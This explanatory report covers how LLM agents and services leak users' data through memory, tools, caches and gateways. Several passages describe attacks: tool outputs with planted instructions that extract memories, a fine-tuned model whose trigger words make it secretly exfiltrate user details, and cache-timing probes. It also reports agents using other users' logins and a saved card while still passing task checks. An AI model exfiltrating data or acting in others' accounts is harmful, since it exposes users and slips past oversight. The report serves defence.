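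Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on a simulated agent running on GPT-5 mini. The agent had 200 medical conversations in its memory, and each search returned three entries. The table compares SPORE with the best of three older methods, which they adapted to work through a tool.

| Where the instruction stays | User requests that call the tool | Records recovered by SPORE | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
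| Only within each request | 200 | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Session history | 1 | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Session history | 20 | 47.0% | 21.5% |
| Long-term memory | 1 | 76.5% | 8.0% |

Gao and colleagues describe the first row as unlimited use because it represents a tool the agent calls all the time, such as web search. The choice of cues matters as well as the timing. Even when the older methods had the same separation between instruction and cue, they found little more after about 100 requests, and by 200 requests SPORE had recovered nearly twice as many records as they had.

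The result in the last row is the most worrying because one call to a malicious tool was enough, but it also depends on the strongest assumptions about the user. After that call, the simulated user asked 200 routine questions in new sessions, on a subject the attacker had chosen so that the questions would retrieve the planted instruction. With less similar questions, recovery fell to 42.0%.

The percentages also depend on the size of the store. A recovery rate of 47.0% means 94 of 200 records, but the same 94 would be under 5% of a store with 2,000. A search for three entries can return at most three new ones, so emptying a larger store takes more calls. Attackers recover more when each search returns more entries (a larger k). In the setting with frequent calls, recovery rose from about 60% with two entries per search to 90.5% with six.

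Users might also notice the attack, because the agent properly answered only 61.5% of their requests in the first setting and 80.0% with 20 calls. Many people would remove a tool that made their assistant fail so often.

SPORE also worked on two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, which makes the result more convincing. With the researchers' own data in the memory, it recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the type of persistence. The separation between users worked as intended in all these tests, because the application searched only the victim's store, on the victim's behalf, before sending what it found to a stranger.

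Warnings in the system prompt reduced recovery in the first setting from 80.0% to 32.5%, and a model that checked tool outputs for planted instructions reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues also warn that some MCP tools require users to log in. The operator of such a tool could identify the user from the login data and link the stolen memories to that person.

### A model with a hidden routine

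The attacks described so far need a malicious tool or document. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) describe an attack that uses a malicious model instead. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist in a field such as medical care or video streaming. Certain ordinary words from that field, such as the name of a drug, then trigger a hidden routine. For each trigger, the training data includes 2,500 examples of the routine, mixed with normal conversations so that the model otherwise behaves as expected.

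When a user's question contains the trigger, the model calls the application's own memory tool and gets details such as the user's name, location and contact information. It encodes them and puts them in the web address of what looks like a search request. The attacker's server decodes the details and returns a relevant passage, worded to steer the conversation toward details the attacker still lacks. For example, a passage about how internet speeds vary by provider and region may lead the user to name theirs.

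Scanning tool descriptions would not detect this attack, because the tools do what their descriptions say. The attacker must persuade someone to download the model and run it with access to stored memory and any web address. Zhang and Pei note that hosted services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed. The shop would be at risk if it ran a free model from an unknown publisher and let it send web requests anywhere.

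### Chat logs in an open storage bucket

Conversations can also leak from storage after the model has processed them. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a leak at 302.ai, a Hong Kong-based company's service that lets customers use models from many developers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On August 2, 2026, researchers found that anyone could open one of the service's storage buckets, a kind of online folder, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes.

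Images, video and audio made up most of the data by size, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs. These contained users' prompts, the models' replies, timestamps and costs, and some included birth dates, contact details and home addresses. At least 26,000 other archives held conversation summaries and files that users had attached. The researchers notified the company on August 11 and saw on September 8 that it had closed the bucket. Cybernews has no evidence that anyone else downloaded the data, though others could have found it in the same way.

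Some of the logs came from the customer support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker. The maker's customers may have known only its name, and had no reason to think that a company in Hong Kong was keeping their messages. The shop's customers would be in the same position if the shop reached its model through such an intermediary.

Cybernews thinks a storage setting was probably wrong by accident, and that alone made the files public. Nobody had to trick a model or install a tool to read them. Training models to refuse, or filtering their answers and tool arguments, can't prevent such a leak, because the model doesn't control who can open the bucket. The company can restrict access to its logs, store less in them and delete them sooner.

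Logs can also contain more than the answers did. If the shop logs complete payloads, each request after the order lookup adds another copy of the order record to the log, including the fraud score, which never appeared in an answer.

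## Memory and conversations shared by several users

The chat logs at 302.ai leaked from storage after the conversations had ended. An application can also mix up its customers' text while running, because it determines whose messages and memories go into each payload.

### One message list for every customer

A few lines of code can cause this. Suppose the shop's program creates an empty message list when it starts. For each incoming message, it adds the message to the list, sends the whole list to the model, and adds the reply. Testing the chat alone, the programmer finds nothing wrong because all the messages come from one person.

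Then the shop opens the chat to everyone. At 10:00, customer A asks the shop to send her parcel to her sister and types the sister's address. At 10:05, customer B, on another computer, asks where his parcel is going. The program adds his question to the same list, so his payload contains A's request, her sister's address and the reply A got. Both customers' messages carry the same user label and read like one conversation, so the model will naturally give B the address of A's sister.

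This leak can happen without an attacker or a model error, and it gets worse with use. If 50 customers send four messages each, the 200th request contains 199 earlier customer messages, 196 of them from other people. The mixing continues until the program restarts or the message list no longer fits in the context window.

*LLMMarshal* (Ridley, 2026), a Brown University thesis, shows how easily developers can make this mistake. A beginner's tutorial for LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, shows how to call a model with a list of past messages. A developer who copies that pattern into a website gets one list for all visitors. Ridley found the same design in DeepCORAG, an application that creates a single message list for every user. Another application, AgriBot, sets up memory shared by all its users but never uses it because of another mistake. DeepCORAG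 isn't deployed, so neither case harmed anyone. These cases show that developers make the error, but not how often it affects real customers.

LangChain also has built-in storage that can keep conversations apart, but only if the developer gives each one a distinct thread ID. If two conversations have the same ID, the library merges their histories without warning. A shop that used surnames as thread IDs would combine the chats of all its customers called Smith. Ridley finds similar gaps in other tools. Zep, which stores and searches chat histories, relies on the developer to link each conversation to the right user, and MemGPT, a memory system, doesn't track whether a memory belongs to one user or to everyone.

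Ridley's own software, LLMMarshal, makes these decisions instead of the developer. It creates a unique ID for each conversation and identifies the user from the browser's login cookie. Before calling the model, it checks that the user belongs to the conversation. If the developer passes the wrong ID, the user gets a refusal instead of someone else's messages. Faults in the software beneath the application can still mix up users' data.

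### A memory store without an owner filter

Keeping each user's message list separate doesn't protect long-term memory if the application puts everyone's entries in one store, because the entry that best matches the current message may belong to any user. If customer B asks whether the courier can leave his parcel somewhere safe, the best match in the shop's shared memory may be a note from customer A's last order, which mentions that she keeps a spare key under a flowerpot.

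Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often a memory store shared by several users returns the wrong person's entries. They filled one with notes containing 763 logins from 99 simulated users of apps such as Gmail and Amazon, then searched it for the five entries closest to each of 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the results included another user's login for that app. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note wording, search method and number of results. Only separating the store by user brought the rate to zero. Login notes for the same app are nearly identical except for the username and password, so more varied memories would probably get mixed up less often.

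An attacker can exploit a pooled store deliberately. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save past requests and reuse them as worked examples for similar new ones. Its attack, MEXTRA, is a message that gets the agent to output those old requests, and sending it takes only an ordinary user's access. The attack worked on both agents tested, which kept all users' records together with no separation by session. If each user had a separate store, the same message would return only the attacker's own requests. Separate stores don't stop every attack, though. Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can extract a user's memories from inside that user's own session.

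Mudgal and colleagues (2026) tested where an application can block leaks between users. Their paper is called MemLeak, but it has nothing to do with the similarly named test of deleted facts by Wang and Zhang. According to Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Mudgal and colleagues traced the leaks among their simulated users to pooled retrieval, and found that any one of three measures could block them:

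- **Partitioned stores.** Each user has a separate store, so a search can't reach anyone else's entries.
- **An owner filter.** All entries are in one store with an owner label, and the search considers only those with the current user's label.
- **A check on the results.** The search covers everyone's entries, and the application discards other people's before it assembles the payload.

All three enforce the same condition, which Lin and colleagues write as

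R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}.

M is the store, q is the search text, π is the person asking, and scope(m) is the set of people allowed to read entry m. The results, R, may contain only entries that π is allowed to read.

The measures differ in how useful the memory remains. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers with the same number of entries each, and how close an entry is in meaning to a search doesn't depend on who owns it. The five closest entries would include one of B's in only about 1 in 200 searches. Checking the results would therefore protect A's key but usually leave B with no memories. In a test by So and colleagues, a filter of this kind left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. The check is more useful as a backup, in case a partition or an owner filter fails.

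### Missing owners and unguarded lookups

All of these measures depend on the application recording the right owner. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system whose developers found a case where it didn't. In their example, Alice writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3 p.m. at the Whitebridge. The system saves her message under her name, but a later step extracts the fact about the meeting and saves it as a new entry with an empty owner field. The system lets everyone read entries that have no owner, so any user could have retrieved Alice's plans.

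The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original message. They warn that any step that creates new entries can cause the same problem if it runs without the user's identity. Summaries can combine several people's entries, so Lin and colleagues call for a separate check on all the source entries before the application releases a summary.

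Correct labels don't help if one of the ways into the store doesn't check them. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a memory service they had built for companies that run many agents. Each company is a tenant, which shares the system with other companies but should see only its own data. Within a company, agents belong to groups, and an entry may be meant for one agent, one group or the whole company. For example, a finance group's billing notes should not reach customer support agents.

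An agent can search MemClaw or request an entry directly by its ID. For direct requests, the service identified the agent correctly but checked only whether the entry belonged to the agent's company. An agent with permission to read only its own group's entries could therefore fetch another group's. The operator fixed this on May 31, 2026, a day after the tests. When the researchers repeated the tests, all 36 unauthorized requests failed and all 36 authorized requests succeeded.

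Search also returned the protected entry in 72 (44%) of the 164 tests where the requesting agent should have found nothing. The researchers ran these tests with a key valid for the whole company and relied on a filter to narrow the results to one group. The tests therefore show that the filter was unreliable, and that a developer can't assume such a filter works without testing it. A separate test with other entries found no leaks between groups in 80 searches, so the 44% is not a general leak rate for the service.

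### When the memory contains someone else's password

Another user's entry in the payload is only an exposure until something happens with it. A stored password is a special case, because the agent can use it to get into that user's account without ever showing it to anyone. So and colleagues separated the steps:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use).

P(use | exposure) is the probability that the agent acts in another user's account once that user's login is in the payload. P(change | use) is the probability that it then changes something there.

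The pooled store exposed other users' logins most of the time, but the agents rarely used them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted in the wrong account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes retrieved from the store described earlier tasks. When the notes read like facts about the current user, it did so in 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30.

The researchers then built a much riskier case. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's working login, under a heading that presented it as saved from the user's own sessions. All seven models they tested used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other user's account in 4 to 15. For DeepSeek, exposure was certain, the agent used the login in 31 of 35 runs, and 10 of those 31 changed the account:

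1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35, or 29%.

When the memory also held the user's own login, misuse by DeepSeek and Sonnet almost disappeared.

The 29% includes only lasting changes to an account, so it leaves out an important part of the harm to privacy. Most of the misuse of Gmail consisted of reading the other person's mail. An agent that opens Alice's inbox while helping Bob puts her messages into his payload and may describe them in its answer.

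Ordinary tests of task success can also miss an agent's use of another user's login. In 29 runs, an agent did this and still passed the official check. In one of them, DeepSeek used another user's saved card to buy the earbuds its own user had asked for, and passed all nine tests.

Writing the owner's name into the note prevented most of this misuse. A typical note began "Earlier session for" and the owner's name, followed by the login. Adding names to the same notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. Putting the name in a tag at the end of a record was less reliable. It reduced misuse from 28 to 0 of 35 runs for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins reduced Sonnet's misuse to 25.

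Names in a note are still only text for the model to interpret. When the researchers put the current user's name on another person's login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. A bug that records the wrong owner could have the same effect, so the shop would still need to keep each user's memory in a separate store.

### Assistants that serve a whole team

Users of a group chat or a workplace assistant want to share some information, so giving each user a separate memory store is not enough. The application has to determine which information each member may see, and these permissions can change when someone joins or leaves.

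Ridley turns some of these decisions into fixed rules. LLMMarshal describes a conversation by six settings, such as whether it is a group chat, how long it lasts and which memories it may use. These give 192 combinations, and eight rules exclude all but 40. Under one rule, a group chat can never draw on everything the assistant remembers about its members. Otherwise, if a team asked why a project was late, the assistant might mention an illness that one member had discussed with it privately. LLMMarshal also fixes the list of members when the chat begins. To add a colleague, the team must start a new conversation, because the earlier messages were written for a smaller audience.

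Fixed rules can't determine which details a task requires, so some of the judgment is left to the model. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in 265 invented scenarios where colleagues share an assistant. The tasks, from areas such as IT, healthcare and public administration, included assigning work and deciding whether a patient could leave the hospital. The scenarios contained no attackers, and every task could be completed without breaking a privacy rule.

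Each fact in a scenario has one label for its relevance to the task and another for the people who may see it. Suppose a colleague wants to arrange a meeting and Maya is unavailable from 10 to 11 because of a medical appointment. Her unavailability is relevant, and the colleague may know about it. The appointment is irrelevant, and only Maya and the personnel department may know about it. Both labels are needed because a fact can also be relevant but off limits to some members of the team. People who checked samples of the labels agreed with 86.5% of the relevance labels and 80.6% of the labels for permitted viewers, so some of the violations are open to dispute.

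Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent can read everything about everyone. In the other two, each person has an agent that starts with only that person's information, and the agents ask each other for the rest. They send their messages either through a coordinator or directly to each other. All the agents had a strong instruction to protect privacy. The table gives averages over eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, without any memory store:

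| Arrangement | Irrelevant facts disclosed | Facts that reached the wrong person | Necessary facts found | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% (by definition) | 96% | 72% |
| Coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70% | 49% |
| Direct messages | 19.0% | 16.3% | 57% | 53% |

Gupta and colleagues assigned the 100% violation rate rather than measuring it, because every user talks to the same agent, which holds all the facts. It describes exposure and doesn't mean that the agent told everyone everything. For the other violation rates, they counted a fact if it appeared in the wrong place in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower.

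Giving each person a separate agent reduced both kinds of violation, but partly because the agents shared less of everything, so they also found fewer of the necessary facts and solved fewer tasks. The drop in solved tasks varied between models. With direct messages, Claude Fable 5.1 disclosed 11.4% of the irrelevant facts and still solved 71% of the tasks, down from 83% as a single agent. GPT-6 Astra disclosed the fewest irrelevant facts as a single agent (19.3%), but with a coordinator it solved only 34% of the tasks. In every arrangement and with every model, at least 79.6% of runs either broke a privacy rule or missed a necessary fact.

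The models rarely disclosed personal facts that were clearly unrelated to the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed only 0.2% of them, but it disclosed 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for Maya's absence, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but weren't. Two tools that filter what the agent passes on reduced disclosure to about 6%, but the agent then found only 75% to 78% of the necessary facts.

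### Why memory improved one score and worsened the other

Gupta and colleagues tested four memory setups: no memory, a private store for each agent, one store that every agent could read and write, and a combination of private and shared stores. They examined the combination most closely, using GPT-5.6 Sol and agents that messaged each other directly. The agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts with memory than without it, depending on the strength of the privacy instruction.

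Memory also reduced the share of irrelevant facts in the agents' messages, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strongest instruction. But with memory, 35.6% to 50.0% of facts reached people who weren't allowed to see them, depending on the instruction, compared with 14.9% to 28.0% without it.

Both changes happened because the agents read from memory instead of asking each other. Suppose Maya's agent saves her 10 o'clock medical appointment in the shared store. A colleague's agent can then check when she is free without messaging her agent, so her agent doesn't send a reply that could mention the appointment. The score for irrelevant facts in messages improves, but the entry is now available to the agents of everyone on the team, including people who would never have asked about her calendar. Gupta and colleagues conclude that memory moved the violations to a different place.

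A deployer who monitored only the messages between agents would see an improvement and miss the larger leak. The tests may also understate the risk in a real workplace, because the researchers emptied the memory after every run. A workplace's shared memory could keep a record of Maya's appointment for months, through many unrelated tasks.

### One user's habits in another user's answers

Shared memory can also make the assistant give wrong answers. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent applies one person's instructions to everyone. In their example, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, later asks the same question and gets the wrong number.

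The researchers wrote 34 such instructions, each reasonable for the person who gave it, and paired them with related tasks from other users. They ran every task with and without the earlier conversation in the shared memory, using GPT-4o. The agent had solved all the tasks without the earlier conversation, but between 57% and 71% of runs went wrong with it, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to conflict, ordinary users would see a lower rate.

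These figures measure wrong answers rather than disclosure. The user who gets the wrong patient count learns nothing private about the colleague who defined "last year". But the text moved from one user's session to another's without any sign to the users, and a private detail could move the same way. In one of the two hospital datasets, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers and 2% were missing answers.

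As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each conversation before storage, keeping the reusable content and removing personal preferences and local definitions. If the model couldn't separate the two safely, it saved nothing. This reduced the failure rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the memory consisted of messages. It worked less well on the two hospital datasets, where the rate fell from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%.

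The hospital agent also saved the program code it had written for earlier questions and copied from it when answering new ones. The cleaning step could remove a sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding command in the code. Removing private data from shared memory poses a similar problem, since a patient's name or number may remain in a saved database query if a developer cleans only the conversation.

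### Private facts planted in a shared workspace

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, tested directly whether private facts get into shared memory. Their system, MIXUA, lets agents that work for different people learn from each other's tasks. For example, if one user's coding agent finds a bug in a public software library, the system must pass on information about the bug to help other users' agents without revealing the first user's details.

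MIXUA saves each lesson for one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, or everyone. The permitted audience must satisfy

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e),

where e is the memory entry, G(e) is the set of users and agents for which the lesson is valid, and D(e) is the set it can reach without exposing anything private. The system divides the record of each task into a private part and a reusable part, and gives them to two separate models. The model that reads the private part can write only to its owner's memory. The one that writes shared entries receives only the reusable part, so it has no private details to leak as long as the division is correct.

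For the main test, the researchers invented five users and hid files containing their personal details, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", in the folders where the agents worked. The agents opened such files in 11% to 26% of their attempts. The researchers then checked the memory of each of four versions of MIXUA about 18,000 times for the planted facts. Three versions had put none of the facts where other users could read them. In the fourth, four checks (0.02%) found facts that other users could read, and a regular review of the whole store eliminated these cases.

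Users' stated preferences for document style, such as a date format or a ban on em dashes, leaked more often. Between 0.9% and 4.8% of checks found one user's preference in memory that another user could read. Leaking a date format is harmless, but the difference suggests that the system works best on obviously private details, such as those in a loan application, which are easier to classify than Maya's 10 o'clock absence.

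MIXUA still did better than simpler stores that received the same private material. Checks found another user's preference 5.5% of the time in a store shared by everyone and 26.3% of the time in stores shared by all users of one agent. Sharing also helped, since agents with MIXUA passed 13 to 16 percentage points more of their tasks than agents without memory.

The results don't carry over directly to a team, because MIXUA can save a lesson for one user or for all users, but not for just the eight people on a project. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore has no proper place for a team's secret, which wouldn't reach the rest of the team if saved in one member's memory and would reach people outside the team if saved in the shared memory.

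## Caches and routing errors that mix users' requests

The shop can keep every customer's messages and memory separate and still show one customer another's data. Payloads and answers pass through other software between the application and the model. To save time and money, much of this software serves all customers at once, reusing open connections and storing results in case they are needed again. An error there can deliver the wrong text even if the application assembled every payload correctly and the model answered each one well.

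### A cancelled request at ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI explained the cause in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind.

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They connected to Redis through an open-source library that kept a pool of open connections for requests to reuse. Each connection had two queues. A request added its query to one, took the next response from the other, and returned the connection to the pool.

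Suppose the server asks for user A's account details and then cancels the request before the answer arrives. A's answer is still on its way when the server reuses the connection to ask for user B's details. The server takes the first answer in the queue, which is A's, and shows it to B.

Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for B's request, and B got an error message. If the type matched, the server accepted the data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, so more connections returned bad data.

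Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

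As with the open storage bucket at 302.ai, the language model was not involved. OpenAI and the library's maintainers fixed the bug. OpenAI also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it, so a leftover answer should cause an error instead of a leak.

Press reports of the fault led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The violations it found went well beyond the fault and included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

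A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The reason was jurisdiction, since Ireland's authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach. The annulment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI of that allegation.

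### Gateways that lose count

Many companies put a gateway between their applications and the model, for example to spread requests over several machines. A gateway may send many customers' requests over one connection and match the answers to them by order alone. If it miscounts once, every later request on that connection gets an answer meant for another request.

Suppose customers A, B and C send questions in that order. The web's standard protocol lets a server send a short interim message, meaning "continue", before its real answer. If the gateway mistakes this message for A's answer, it gives A's real answer to B, B's to C, and C's to whoever asks next. Each of them gets a sensible reply to a stranger's question, and this can continue until the connection closes. An attacker can sometimes cause this mismatch deliberately by sending a request that states the wrong length, a technique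 known as request smuggling.

The ChatGPT fault returned stored account data, but this error sends users each other's complete answers, which can repeat anything in the payload. A provider's promise not to retain data doesn't prevent this, because the error swaps answers in transit.

### A stored answer with no owner

A semantic cache saves the cost of running the model. It stores finished answers and serves one again when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. If q is the new question, qᵢ a stored question and aᵢ its answer, the cache returns aᵢ when

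sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ θ,

where sim is the similarity measure used in memory retrieval and θ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

At 10:00, customer A asks the shop's assistant, "Where is my order?" The model calls the order lookup and answers that her parcel will reach 14 Mill Lane on Tuesday. The application saves the question and answer in the cache. At 10:05, customer B types the same question. Its similarity to the saved question is 1, so the cache returns A's answer. B sees A's address and delivery day, and probably thinks his own parcel is going to the wrong house.

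Neither the model nor the order lookup runs for B, so the lookup's access checks and the system prompt's rules have no effect. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because the two questions are identical. The cache lacks a customer identifier. If c is the customer asking and cᵢ the customer whose question produced the stored answer, the condition should be

cᵢ = c and sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ θ.

The shop could still share answers about its returns policy, as long as the model wrote them without any customer's data in the payload.

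*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) contrasts semantic caches, which match requests by closeness of meaning, with exact-match caches, which require identical text. In an exact-match cache, the operator can separate customers by mixing a secret value for each one, called a salt, into the key under which it stores an entry, so the same text has a different key for each customer. A salt doesn't change the meaning of the text, so a semantic cache needs a separate index for each customer.

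Attackers can also deliberately search a shared semantic cache. Addagada cites an attack called InputSnatch, which probes such a cache with questions on many subjects. Its developers reported extraction rates of 43% to 100% across thirteen legal fields.

### What a fast response reveals

A prefix cache stores intermediate calculations instead of answers. For each token in a payload, the model calculates numbers that depend on that token and everything before it. Two payloads with the same opening produce the same numbers for that part, so the provider can calculate them once and reuse them. At the shop, every customer's payload begins with the same 3,700 tokens of instructions and tool definitions.

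A correctly working prefix cache never gives one user another's text. It finds a match only if a user's request already begins with the cached text, and it adds nothing to the payload. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the response is the same as it would be without the cache.

Caching makes the response start sooner. Addagada timed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on payloads with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. Someone with a copy of a confidential contract could send it to a service that shares its cache between users and learn from a fast response that another user had recently sent the same document, but not who that user was.

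Guessing unknown text is much harder. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, stores the computation in blocks of 16 tokens, and an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly to see any effect. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10⁸³. With a form, however, an attacker may know every word except an eight-digit account number, which leaves at most 10⁸ possibilities. Checking whether someone recently asked about one particular account takes a single request. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than they protect a field in a known template.

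### The 2024 audit and PromptPeek

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services shared their caches in this way. In September and October 2024, they used one account to send prompts of 5,000 random letters. They then used another account to send prompts with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 times for completely new prompts. Before concluding that a cache was shared, they required a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests.

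The researchers found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of these shared the cache between unrelated users. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers for searches. GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer organization, as the companies had documented. After the researchers reported their results to the providers, at least five made changes, and OpenAI fixed the problem.

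The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported that it was reusing stored computation, but its response times did not differ. Detection accuracy also fell toward chance as prompt length approached zero.

Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to read unknown prompts from the timing signal. An attacker would have to guess the text token by token, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched. Repeating a measurement didn't help, because each guess also enters the cache, so a fast second response may only reflect the attacker's own earlier request.

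*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got much further in the laboratory. Its attack, PromptPeek, uses the order of responses to recover a victim's prompt one token at a time. When several requests are waiting, SGLang, another program for running models, can first serve those with the longest opening already in its cache. The attacker sends several guesses for the next token, and the correct one is served ahead of the others. The attacker then adds that token to the known text and repeats the process.

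On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the victim's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template around it. The figure was 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. In one test with a known template, 60 requests were enough to recover the gender, age, weight and height a person had entered.

These tests used a single graphics processor and simulated users, and the attacker knew how the server ordered its requests. A commercial service may spread requests over many machines with separate caches. PromptPeek therefore shows how much a shared cache can leak when conditions favor the attacker. The audit is better evidence of what an outsider could do to commercial services in 2024.

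### Separate companies, shared accounts

Large providers now keep different companies' caches apart. OpenAI doesn't share them across organizations, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that Azure doesn't share them across subscriptions. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace within each organization on its own interface, but only by organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

These rules don't separate the shop's customers from each other, because the shop is a single organization. Two new customers have no stored memories, so their payloads are identical up to their first messages. One could paste in a long letter and use the response time to test whether the other had pasted the same one. On OpenAI's newer models, the cache normally matches only at the ends of messages, so the customer would have to guess the other's entire message. OpenAI lets the shop set a separate cache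 key for each customer and recommends doing so to guard against such probing.

Companies that resell access to models can undo the providers' separation. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested five open-source gateways that forward many customers' requests. None of them gave each customer a separate provider account by default. In the test, Alice sent a long random text through a gateway, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent a different one. OpenAI reports how many tokens of each request it read from the cache, so there was no need to measure time. With both customers on one provider account, the counts were

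0, 1,408, 1,408, 0

at all five gateways. The second number tells Bob that someone has already sent the text. Anthropic's models produced the same pattern.

Sun and colleagues also found reads across accounts for 12 of 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter. One model showed none, and the other 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results. In tests of one model, OpenRouter's shared accounts leaked in all five trials, but the leak disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key.

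Exact token counts also make it easier to extract unknown text. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used 258 requests, including control tests, to recover a planted sequence of eight words, each from a list of four. There were 65,536 possible sequences, but an ordinary prompt has far more, and some of their broader attempts failed when requests no longer reached the same cache.

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay cached responses until they look like uncached ones. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, explain why this doesn't work. A cached request frees the machine sooner, so every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. An attacker can send small requests of their own just before and after the guess, and use their timing even if the provider disguises the response to the guess itself. Sun and Xiao measure success as

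advantage = P(answer "cached" | cached) − P(answer "cached" | not cached),

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single guess of 256 tokens or more reached at least 0.98. Random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server.

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal but prevents reuse of the shared instructions across customers. Sun and colleagues propose that customers share a cache for the public opening of the prompt and use separate caches from the first private token onward. In their cost model, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5% over a fully shared cache, while complete separation more than doubled them.

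### Telling a leak from invented text

A user who receives a stranger's data can't tell from the text alone that it was leaked, because models can also invent convincing names, file paths and whole projects, or repeat passages from their training data. The records of the request are much more informative if they include the payload sent to the model, the model's output and the answer the user received.

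| Where the foreign text appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the payload | A mix-up before the model ran, for example in stored messages or memory |
| In the model's output, but not in the payload | Invented text, training data, or a fault in the software that runs the model |
| Only in the answer the user received | A mix-up after the model ran, in a gateway, connection or answer cache |

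If the text first appears in the model's output, investigators need to find the same text in another customer's session. The text has to be distinctive, because common program code would match many sessions. Researchers can plant a random string in one account and watch for it in another.

The third kind of evidence is the provider's own analysis of the cause. OpenAI named the faulty library in its account of the March 2023 incident, explained why cancelled requests triggered the bug, and gave the hours and data involved. The more recent reports contain no comparable analysis.

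**Claude, June 5, 2026.** Several users said that Anthropic's Claude models had returned answers to other people's prompts. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes screenshots and firsthand reports, including a widely shared case in which one person's task appeared in an unrelated user's response. Anthropic's status page listed "elevated errors" on five models. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, the errors lasted from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC, and Anthropic's incident report did not mention any exposure of customer data.

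A leak is plausible but unproven. Several users made similar complaints during a confirmed fault, which is better evidence than one strange answer, and a gateway error could produce exactly what they described. But cside offers no request records or confirmed original for the text users saw, and Anthropic has not confirmed a leak. cside's comparison with the ChatGPT fault is based on similar symptoms, not a known cause. The company also sells monitoring software.

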